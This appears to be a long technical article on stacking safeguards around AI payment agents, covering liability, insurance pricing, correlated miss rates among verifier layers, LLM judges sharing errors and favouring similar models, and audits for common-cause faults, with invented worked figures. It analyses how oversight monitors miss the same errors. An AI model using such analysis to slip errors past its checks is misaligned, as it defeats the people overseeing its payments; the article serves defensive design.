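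The company has to detect an error before the period ends. If it reconciles its bank statement only on the last of the month's 20 working days, the ten-day limit will have passed for any duplicate instant transfer made in the first nine days, or about 45% of all such duplicates if they occur evenly through the month. Daily reconciliation would find each duplicate with at least nine days left, although the recipient may already have spent the money.

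A mistaken payment to an honest supplier is easier to recover, but recovery can be slow. Northfield Packaging might offer to deduct the €18,400 from future bills, which would take more than 20 months at €900 a month.

For the worked example, assume that supplier statements reveal 10 of the 15 mix-ups within a month and the company recovers 80% of the money involved. The other five are discovered much later, and it recovers half. In total, it recovers €193,200 and loses €82,800, which is the 30% loss assumed earlier. Finding all 15 within a month would recover another €27,600.

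### Who bears the remaining loss

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent loses money. In practice, the user bears the loss, and companies are writing this into their contracts. Blaze Media (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi have told customers that they accept responsibility for an agent's mistakes if they let it into an account and allow it to handle money there. The law firm Goodwin already considered this largely settled for users who hand over their credentials, so the terms may mainly make it explicit. US consumers can't sign away their federal rights over unauthorised electronic transfers, but those rights help little if the law treats the agent's payment as authorised.

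Agent providers are protecting themselves in the same way. According to El Balad's *مساعد الذكاء الاصطناعي Instinct يُثير مخاوف أمنية واسعة بشأن الخصوصية والبيانات*, which cites TechCrunch, the terms of the personal assistant Instinct make the assistant the user's legal representative in financial transactions and make the user fully responsible for its errors and unintended decisions. If those terms are enforceable, Annica Benning would have to pay for the bikini she says she never approved.

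In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose sharing the loss through the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding and releasing money. For work such as writing a report, a third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until an evaluator accepts the result. If the agent needs the customer's own money before anyone can check its work, escrow isn't enough, and an underwriter can insure the job.

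In the paper's example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The agent's provider charges $2, and the underwriter asks for a $0.20 premium from the user and a $1 deposit as collateral from the provider. If the provider won't pay the deposit, the user must sign to accept the whole risk before the job can go ahead. If the insured job fails, the user files a claim with the bank's receipt as evidence, and the underwriter pays up to an agreed limit.

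To test the standard, Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with a simple pricing rule:

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Here p is the estimated chance of a loss, M the customer's money, D the provider's collateral and λ the underwriter's margin. With no margin, users insured 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When λ was 1, which doubles the premium, users insured only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. An underwriter that recognised none of the risky jobs set its prices so low that users insured 82% of jobs, and it made by far the largest loss.

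The simulation shows how the rules interact. Hua and colleagues state that they did not calibrate it to real failure rates. The average job had a 15% chance of failing, almost a hundred times the error rate among executed payments in the example. The reported fall in losses leaves out the premiums users paid, so it overstates how much better off they were. Two of the paper's seven authors work for t54.ai, the startup that publishes the standard's code.

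Hua and colleagues consider estimating risk the main obstacle, and the earlier calculations on confidence scores suggest why. To confirm a low error rate, an underwriter would need over a thousand carefully checked payments from every client, and a new set each time the model changed.

Even with an accurate estimate, insurance may not be worthwhile for the company in the example. It expects to lose €82,800 a month, and an underwriter with a 30% margin would charge about €108,000 to cover that. The expected loss is about 0.05% of the €174 million it pays out, so the company could probably set the money aside itself. A small firm that could not survive losing a single €18,400 payment would have a better reason to buy insurance.

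## Calculating how many errors get past all the layers

Pricing the remaining risk, or deciding whether to pay for another safeguard, requires an estimate of how many wrong payments get past every layer before execution. The usual method is to multiply the layers' miss rates. Under this product rule, if one check misses 10% of wrong payments and another misses 20%, together they miss 2%. Five layers that each miss 20% would together miss only 0.03%, so mediocre safeguards can look excellent when combined.

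Răduță and colleagues use the product rule to argue for HALO. They argue that a single judge model with a 95% catch rate still lets through one unsupported answer in twenty. They say adding layers helps because the share of hallucinations that escape is the product of the layers' miss rates. They specify in one place that the layers must be independent, but elsewhere they treat the product as an upper bound on what remains, which is wrong if the layers tend to miss the same errors. They concede that the judge shares some of the generating model's biases, and they rely on checks against the source text to break the correlation.

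Their experiment doesn't test the claim. It measures how well two of the six layers, a text-matching check and a judge model, each separate good responses from bad ones. The judge did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.84 compared with 0.64 for the text-matching check, and averaging the two scores did slightly worse than using the judge alone. None of these figures shows how often both layers missed the same hallucination, which is what the product rule is meant to predict.

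### When multiplying is safe

The product rule is exact if each layer's miss rate counts only the errors that reached that layer. The worked example has used such rates so far: 40% for the provenance check, 50% for the verifier, 75% for the comparison of repeated runs and 50% for the clerk. Their product is 7.5%, which corresponds to the 15 wrong payments that the bank executed. This calculation doesn't assume independence, because the clerk's 50% covers only the mix-ups that got past the earlier layers.

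Companies rarely have such figures. A vendor has usually measured its verifier on a general sample of errors, including many that an earlier layer would have caught. Multiplying stand-alone miss rates assumes that when one layer misses an error, the next is no more likely than usual to miss it.

This assumption failed in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, but they stopped only six.

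### Averaging over individual errors

The correct calculation starts from individual errors. Let m₁(e) be the chance that the first layer misses a particular error e, m₂(e) the chance that the second misses it, and so on. For n layers,

joint miss rate = average over all errors of [m₁(e) × m₂(e) × … × mₙ(e)]

The product rule takes the averages first and then multiplies them. For two layers, the two methods differ by a covariance:

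joint miss rate = (average of m₁ × average of m₂) + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If one layer has the same miss rate for every error, the covariance is zero and the product rule gives the right answer.

This formula makes a weaker assumption, that the layers don't influence each other for any given error. The assumption could fail if the clerk sees a green tick from the verifier on her screen, because she might then check the payment less carefully.

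To see how much the covariance matters, take a simpler stack with three layers and give each one a separate miss rate for each kind of error. All the rates are invented:

| Layer | Misses of the 120 invented numbers | Misses of the 80 supplier mix-ups | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | 1% | 100% | 40.6% |
| Verifier | 5% | 50% | 23.0% |
| Clerk | 20% | 80% | 44.0% |

We now assume that the provenance check misses 1% of invented numbers, because its log may have faults. In this version the clerk must approve every payment, so she catches fewer mix-ups than the clerk who reviewed only 32 selected payments a day.

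The product rule multiplies the last column:

0.406 × 0.230 × 0.440 = 4.1%, or 8.2 of the 200 wrong proposals

The correct calculation treats the two kinds of error separately:

```
invented numbers:    120 x 0.01 x 0.05 x 0.20 =  0.012
supplier mix-ups:     80 x 1.00 x 0.50 x 0.80 = 32.0

total = 32.0
```

The true figure is almost four times the prediction. About €589,000 a month would go to the wrong supplier, compared with the €151,000 the company expected from the product rule. Practically all of the errors that get through are mix-ups. Most of the gap between the true and predicted figures appears after only two layers. The provenance check and the verifier together miss 20.0% of errors. The product rule predicts 9.3%, and the covariance adds the other 10.7 percentage points.

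A company that knows only the three averages can tell only that between 0 and 46 errors will get through, depending on how much the layers' misses overlap. The upper limit is the 23% that the best layer misses, because every error that gets through must pass that layer. Until the company has separate rates for each kind of error, 46 is the safe number to plan for.

Even the 32.0 is uncertain, because it treats all 80 mix-ups as equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that the verifier always catches 40 of them and never the other 40, and that the clerk always catches a particular 16 and never the rest. Their miss rates are still 50% and 80%. But 40 mix-ups get through if the verifier also catches all of the clerk's 16, and 24 get through if it catches none of them. The higher figure seems more likely, because names that the clerk can easily tell apart are probably easy for the verifier too.

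### Choosing the next layer

Suppose the company changes its payee check to send the bank the name printed on the invoice, and accepts the false alarms that trading names cause. If the check misses 10% of each kind of error, the number of wrong payments that get through falls from 32.0 a month to 3.2.

Other improvements would do much less. A second verifier with the same miss rates as the first would leave 16 wrong payments, and that optimistically assumes the two judge each mix-up independently. A provenance check that caught every invented number would prevent about one wrong payment every seven years.

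A layer with a poor average can be a very good addition if its weaknesses are the opposite of another layer's. Imagine some code that compares the address on the invoice with the address in the supplier record. It never looks at account numbers, so it misses all 120 invented ones, but assume that it misses only 5% of the mix-ups. Its average miss rate is 62%, far worse than the verifier's 23%. The next table shows what happens when the company adds each of them to the provenance check:

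| Layer added to the provenance check | Average miss rate | Errors the product rule predicts | Errors that get through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 23% | 18.7 | 40.1 |
| Address comparison | 62% | 50.3 | 5.2 |

A buyer who compared averages would choose the verifier and get nearly eight times as many wrong payments. The address comparison does better than the product rule predicts because its covariance with the provenance check is negative.

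### Where the formula comes from

Engineers first worked out this theory for ordinary software. They hoped to make critical programs, such as flight controls, more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why the programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

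In their model, every input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the share of all the programs that teams might write for the task that would fail on x. Because the teams work separately, the chance that two programs both fail on a given input is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise, so when difficulty varies, two programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a pair of coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% the product rule predicts.

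The gap is small for the coins because 40% and 60% are close together. It can be much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example in which 99% of inputs cause no trouble to any program, and a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. By the product rule, a pair should fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%. Adding the second program therefore removes about a third of the failures, rather than the 99% or more implied by the product rule. Supplier payments may well follow the same pattern, since most invoices are routine and a few involve near-identical names.

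Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a system would need. In one example, five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when some inputs are harder than others. In another, the best number is seven, and adding more raises the failure rate. This can happen with majority voting because, if more than half of all possible programs would fail on an input, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

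Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. They found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. This correlation reduced the benefit of using extra programs, but groups of three that voted were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs.

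Eckhardt and Lee's model applies to two copies of the same verifier, because both are likely to miss the same errors. With the miss rates assumed above, one copy misses 46 of the 200 errors. Under the product rule, both copies would miss 10.6 of them, whereas averaging over the errors gives 20.3.

Layers of different kinds need the more general model in Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), which covers programs developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so in principle the layers can fail together less often than independent layers would.

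Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applied the same idea to hardware, such as two types of pump in an emergency cooling system. In an example with invented data, a mixed pair of components fails on 6.6% of demands, compared with 9.1% and 7.6% for pairs of the same type. The mixed pair's rate is still more than twice the 2.9% expected if failures were independent. He also shows that if an engineer has no reason to prefer two components of type A to two of type B, one of each is the better choice on average.

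Littlewood warns that negative correlation may be very rare in practice. Payment systems might achieve it more easily than redundant pumps or programs. Two programs written for the same task tend to struggle with the same inputs, but a company can choose an address comparison because it examines a field that the provenance check doesn't compare.

### Counting the correct payments too

A layer's effect also depends on how many correct payments it stops. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, combines the two in a simple rule for what he calls a gate, which is any check that accepts or rejects an answer:

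odds after the gate = odds before × (share of correct answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted)

The odds are the number of correct proposals for every wrong one. The company in the example starts with 9,800 correct proposals and 200 wrong ones, so the odds are 49 to 1. Suppose the verifier accepts 99% of the correct proposals and 23% of the wrong ones. Dividing 99% by 23% gives about 4.3, and multiplying the starting odds by this ratio raises them to about 211 to 1. Counting the accepted proposals gives the same result, since 9,702 correct ones and 46 wrong ones remain.

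If several gates err independently, each gate's ratio multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right. In Aksu's example, a model is right 55% of the time and every gate has a ratio of 4. After one gate, 83.0% of the accepted answers are right, and after five, 99.92% are. Reaching 99.9% by majority vote would take about 1,400 attempts at each problem. This calculation is another form of the product rule and also assumes independence.

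Aksu proves two limits that apply when the assumption fails. First, gates that all read the same evidence can't together do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. If nothing in the invoice or the supplier file distinguishes the two Northfields, ten verifiers reading those documents can't tell which is right. Second, voting quickly becomes less useful when voters share errors. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two voters, a vote among a thousand is about as steady as a vote among ten independent voters. Aksu leaves open what happens to a series of gates that are only partly correlated.

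### Running the same check several times

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) fills that gap with a model of interchangeable gates. Each wrong answer has its own chance α of passing a gate, the same at every gate. It passes k gates with probability α^k, so the share of errors that pass all of them is the average of α^k over all wrong answers. This is the earlier averaging formula applied to identical layers.

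To get numbers, Han lets α follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. He describes how much α varies by the correlation ρ between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer:

ρ = variance of α ÷ [average α × (1 − average α)]

If all errors are equally hard to catch, ρ is 0 and the product rule holds. If every error is either always caught or always missed, ρ is 1 and a second gate adds nothing. For an average miss rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3, Han's formula gives these results:

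| Gate | Share it misses of the errors that reach it | Errors past all gates so far | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51% | 15.3% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 62% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 69% | 6.6% | 0.8% |

All four gates are equally good, but the later ones receive errors that are harder to catch. The first gate removes most of the obvious mistakes, so the second receives mainly the harder ones, and the fourth receives little else. Eight times as many errors get past all four gates as the product rule predicts. Reaching the 0.8% that the rule predicts for four gates would take about 17.

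The prediction for a single verifier is correct whatever the correlation, so a company that tests one thoroughly will get an accurate miss rate for it. The company would be wrong to use that rate to predict how many errors would get past if it added three more copies.

There may be some errors that no gate can detect, however many gates there are. A hundred copies of the provenance check, for example, would still let all 80 mix-ups through. If no gate can detect 5% of all errors, the joint miss rate can't fall below 5%, which would be 10 wrong payments a month in the example. Under Aksu's rule, all the gates together could then multiply the odds by at most 20.

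### When more gates lower reliability

Han's most surprising result is that when gates also reject correct answers, adding more gates can eventually lower the share of correct answers among those accepted. A verifier may repeatedly reject a correct answer that looks odd, such as a genuine invoice in an unusual format. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that a gate accepts on average 67% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. One gate raises the share of correct answers among those accepted from 50% to 69.0%. Five gates raise it to 78.7%, but it falls with further gates, to 62.3% after twenty. If the gates' errors were independent, the share would be 98.2% after five gates and nearly 100% after twenty.

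The reversal happens because only answers that passed the earlier gates reach the later ones. In this example, the wrong answers left after five gates are so convincing that the sixth gate accepts 77.7% of them. It accepts only 76.5% of the remaining correct answers, because there are few correct answers that the verifier almost never rejects.

Each extra gate still reduces the number of wrong answers that pass, even though their share of the accepted answers rises. Han's formulas also imply that five of these gates would reject 82% of the correct answers, and twenty would reject 99%. A company that held every rejected payment for a person to review would notice the large number of held invoices long before it added a sixth gate.

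The reversal is more dangerous if the agent redrafts each rejected payment from scratch until one passes. Every invoice then ends in a payment, so when a smaller share of accepted drafts is correct, more payments are wrong. This is another reason to limit retries and then hold the payment.

Han tested his method only on simulated data. He generated batches of 4,000 cases with known correlations, and the method recovered them, which confirms that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. He chose the correlation of 0.3 for illustration and reports no measurements from a real verifier. He does cite a study in which nine judge models provided about as much information as two independent votes. A company could estimate the correlation for its own verifier from repeated verdicts in its logs.

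The larger limitation for payments is that Han treats the gates as interchangeable. His model suits a company that runs one verifier several times, or several verifiers that tend to miss the same errors. It doesn't fit a stack of a provenance check, a bank's record of account holders and a clerk, because an error that is hard for one of these to catch may be easy for another. Han acknowledges that such a stack needs a separate miss rate for each gate on each error. The table with separate rates for invented numbers and supplier mix-ups is a rough version of this, and a company can add a column for each other kind of error it knows about.

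## Finding out why layers fail together and making them more independent

Several layers can miss the same wrong payment because it is hard for all of them to recognise, as with the two Northfields. They can also fail together because of a common cause, a single fault that weakens several layers at once, such as one false entry in the supplier file.

### One false entry and six layers

Suppose a clerk once confirmed "Northfield Paper" as a trading name of Northfield Packaging, and a colleague approved the entry after looking at the same screen. Invoice NP-2291 now arrives from Northfield Paper. The agent searches for that name, finds two matching records and picks S-1077, which belongs to Northfield Packaging. The layers then respond as follows:

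1. Grounding: The provenance check finds a proper source for every value and passes the payment. A stricter rule that the payee's name must match the invoice would pass it too, because the file now lists that name.
2. Schemas, limits and account checks: Northfield Packaging is an approved supplier and the amount is under the cap. The software sends the bank the name Northfield Packaging, which matches the account.
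3. Verifier: The record states that Northfield Paper is a trading name of the payee, so the difference in names no longer counts against the payment.
4. Comparison of repeated runs: Every run searches the same file. If the search lists S-1077 first, they will probably all choose it. If they disagree, the payment goes to a reviewer, who will probably look in the same file.
5. User confirmation: Code asks the clerk only when the names differ. It now treats the two names as one and doesn't ask.
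6. Checks after the transaction: The bank statement agrees with the company's records. Northfield Paper's own statement finally exposes the error, because it lists the invoice as unpaid.

In the worked example, the verifier, the comparison of runs and the clerk stopped 65 of the 80 supplier mix-ups. For this supplier they would now probably stop none, and the mistake could recur with every invoice. If Northfield Paper sends four typical invoices a month, €73,600 could go to the wrong firm before its next statement arrives.

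The supplier's statement exposes the error because it comes from outside the supplier file. The bank could catch the error before the payment if the company sent the name on the invoice to the bank.

### Auditing each pair of layers

A company can look for such faults in advance by asking what each pair of layers has in common. The audit should include the agent, because a verifier that shares the agent's weaknesses will tend to accept its errors.

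1. List the agent and the layers. In the example there are seven items, which make 21 pairs.
2. For each pair, write down what the two share under eight headings: model, training data, prompt, retrieved record, interface, software, operator and time pressure.
3. For each shared thing, think of one specific fault in it and work out how both layers would respond.
4. If both would let the payment through, look for another layer that doesn't rely on the faulty thing. If there is none, that one fault is enough to cause a loss.
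5. Repeat the audit after any change to the model, the prompts, the supplier software or the staff's duties.

The table gives one entry under each heading:

| Shared thing | Pair | Fault that both could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Agent and verifier | Both favour the supplier listed first |
| Training data | Agent and another company's model | Both have learned that firms often shorten their names on invoices |
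| Prompt | Agent and comparison of runs | An instruction permits partial name matches |
| Retrieved record | Provenance check and verifier | The record lists a false trading name |
| Interface | Clerk and reviewer of held payments | The screen cuts both names to "Northfield Pa" |
| Software | Provenance check and approval screen | The same code reads "18.400,00" as 18.4 |
| Operator | Clerk and statement check | One person approves a payment and later explains away the discrepancy |
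| Time pressure | Clerk and reviewer of held payments | Both rush at the end of the month |

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a similar list for software security, where related models may write, defend and test the same code. He points out that two companies' models usually share public training data, so buying from a second vendor removes only some of the overlap. He also defines a ratio for measuring what remains, which for payments would be:

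ratio = verifier's miss rate on the agent's own errors ÷ its miss rate on errors planted independently

A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means the verifier is worse at catching this agent's errors than errors from elsewhere. If the verifier misses 50% of the agent's own errors but only 30% of those planted by staff, the ratio is about 1.7. The ratio may also be high because planted errors are more obvious, so staff should model them on mistakes the agent really makes. Ghanem acknowledges that his central claim, that models from one source fail together across all three roles, is still untested.

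AI safety techniques can also fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assess seven alignment techniques, or methods for building AI systems that do not cause harm, against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques that are easy to add to current models share almost all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Six of the seven techniques could fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to one that fails less often. For the same reason, the address comparison was a better choice than the verifier in the earlier calculation, even though it performed worse on average.

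Their table contains judgements rather than measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. A payments team can test which layers fail together by putting a false trading name in a test copy of the supplier file and seeing which layers miss it.

### Two tools from process safety

Engineers at chemical plants use a method called layer of protection analysis, which has strict rules about which safeguards they may count. They consider one accident at a time, such as a tank that overflows because its level gauge has failed. A safeguard counts as an independent protection layer if it can prevent the accident by itself, is open to audit, and does not depend on the fault that started the accident or on another safeguard they have counted. An alarm that takes its reading from the failed gauge therefore doesn't count. By convention, a safeguard must also work at least nine times in ten.

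This test works well for payments when applied to one kind of error at a time. The provenance check counts as a layer against invented account numbers if it misses only 1% of them, but not against supplier mix-ups, because it misses all of them. No layer before execution counts against the false trading name, because they all rely directly or indirectly on the faulty record in the supplier file, which plays the same role here as the level gauge.

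The test fits less well in other respects. Engineers can often treat a valve's failure as random, estimate how often it happens from past tests, and expect that rate to stay the same until the next test. A verifier, however, may miss the same supplier every time yet do well on a general sample, and its provider may change the model without notice. The rule also undervalues partial safeguards. It would give the example's verifier no credit against mix-ups, although the verifier stops half of them.

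For duplicate equipment, such as two identical pumps, engineers often use a beta-factor. This is the share β of one component's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other. If each fails with probability q, then

chance that both fail = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If two components each fail 1% of the time (q) and 10% of those failures have a shared cause (β), both fail together about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times as often as if they failed independently. For hardware, engineers usually assume a β between about 1% and 10%.

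β has to be much higher for verifiers. With the miss rates assumed in the previous section, two copies of the example's verifier both miss 20.3 of the 200 wrong proposals, which corresponds to a β of about 34%. The formula is a reasonable shorthand for running one verifier twice, but it describes the whole stack poorly. It assumes two similar components and can't represent a pair that fails together less often than independent components would, such as the provenance check and the address comparison.

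### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment that Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

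Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its results. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes, and the shared faults they examined affected programs from both universities. About half of all the faults they found involved at least two programs.

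Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. A recent repetition supports the main finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the same entry test failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

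Again, much of the overlap came from one misunderstanding. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Different agents made this mistake, and in different languages. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

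This is another reason to test any check that a model has written. If that model misunderstood a rule, the agent may well misunderstand it too.

A company can't learn from either experiment how strongly its own layers depend on each other. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at the level of reliability that life-critical software requires. The problem is easier for payments, because a company with 80 mix-ups a month can count how often two layers miss the same one.

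### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models tend to share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another dataset, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, where chance would give about 13%.

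This kind of agreement matters if a second model chooses the supplier separately and code compares the two choices, because the payment still passes if both models choose the same wrong supplier. But the 60% does not measure how often both models are wrong, so it is not a joint miss rate.

Models from the same company agreed more often in the multiple-choice data, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly stated connection.

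Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they err independently. Their measure therefore compares the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

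Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' answers as right or wrong without seeing the official answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also report that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, upgrading both an agent and its verifier could make their mistakes less independent.

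Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, and he compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges,

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors]

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

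Other panels gave similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for e-commerce, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes.

None of these studies tested a transaction agent. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and ratings of job applicants, and Goel and colleagues used exam-style questions. Kohli's judges classified sentences and, in another test, chose the better of two answers. SynthAVE is the closest to commerce, but it covers product labels, not payments. The closest evidence about an agent's actions is Anthropic's test of approval prompts, where people caught few of the commands that the classifier had missed. Results for payments would probably point in the same direction, but the correlation may be stronger or weaker.

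### Ways to make a layer more independent

Each remedy removes something that a check shares with the agent but leaves other things shared:

| Remedy | What it removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh session | The agent's earlier reasoning | Model, training data, records |
| Another company's model | The model and some of its training | Public training data, records |
| Ordinary code | The model's judgement | Records, and a model's mistakes if a model wrote the code |
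| Different evidence | The record that may be wrong | Software that reads or displays both sources |
| A person | The model and its training | Records, screen, time pressure, the agent's suggestion |

Reviewing in a fresh session is the easiest change to make and probably the least effective. It may help with the blind spot Tsui found for errors in a model's own replies, but in Song's experiment it was not clearly better than reviewing in the original session. Changing the prompt also seems to do little. When Kohli reworded his prompt, reversed the order of the options or raised the temperature, the panel was still worth 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94.

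The benefit of using another company's model varies. In SynthAVE, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's study the difference was only about 0.05, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies.

These correlations can show what a second verifier might contribute. Suppose that it misses half of the 80 supplier mix-ups, as the first does, and that SynthAVE's correlations hold for those misses:

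| Second verifier | Correlation | Mix-ups that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 40 |
| Same family | 0.53 | 31 |
| Different family | 0.34 | 27 |
| Fully independent | 0 | 20 |

The second model must also be good enough for the task. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song compared pairs of reviews on his 150 planted errors, using material that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. A fresh-session review by Claude and a review by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

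A cheap verifier can miss a larger share of an agent's mistakes as the agent improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check answers to school mathematics problems without seeing the official solutions. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are apparently more convincing. A company that upgrades its agent should therefore measure the verifier's miss rate again, even if the verifier is the same.

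On harder problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while two stronger verifiers accepted only 5% to 9%. One of them, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected about one correct answer in seven. That is far too many for a payments department, where nearly every proposal is correct.

Ordinary code avoids the model's errors of judgement but inherits errors in its inputs, as the provenance check did with the false trading name.

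Different evidence offers more protection because it can expose errors in the record itself. It is also the only way to overcome Aksu's limit on checks that all read the same documents. A company can get different evidence from the bank's record of the account holder, a purchase order that another department entered, or a call to the supplier on a number that didn't come from the supplier file. The audit should trace each source to its origin, because a purchase order system that copies supplier names from the same file adds no new evidence about those names.

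Even with only one set of documents, it may help to make the model approach them in two different ways. Dai, Liu and colleagues did this for descriptions of what a computer program should do, in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026). A model translates the description into two formal languages, and the system accepts the result only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. The system builds the languages so that the model can't carry the structure of one version over to the other.

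In one task described by Dai and colleagues, the same wrong translation appeared in 8 of 30 attempts and the correct one in only 5, so a vote would choose the wrong one. On two sets of coding tasks, their method raised the proportion of accepted translations that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best alternative they tried. The gains depended on the difference in structure, so using two languages was not enough by itself.

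A payment system could use this idea, although nobody seems to have tested it there. One model could identify the supplier from the name on the invoice, while another, unable to see the name, used the address and the goods. Code would then compare the two supplier IDs. The false trading name would mislead only the first model, so the IDs would differ and the code would stop the payment.

### Whether a person is independent

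People also make similar mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did in the 1980s without language models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on his tasks, which is better than the models. The estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and takes the majority view of such annotators as the correct answer.

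People and models also seem to struggle with the same cases. Kohli's panel disagreed more often on items where people disagreed, with a correlation of 0.30. The two Northfields are likely to confuse both a tired clerk and a language model, because their names look alike and they sell similar things. The Anthropic result is consistent with this, but the testers may have been careless rather than confused by the same commands.

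Ghanem adds that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Asking the clerk "Who sent this?" before showing her the agent's choice therefore keeps her judgment independent as well as keeping her attentive. The reviewer of a held payment should likewise see the documents before seeing the verifier's reason for the hold.

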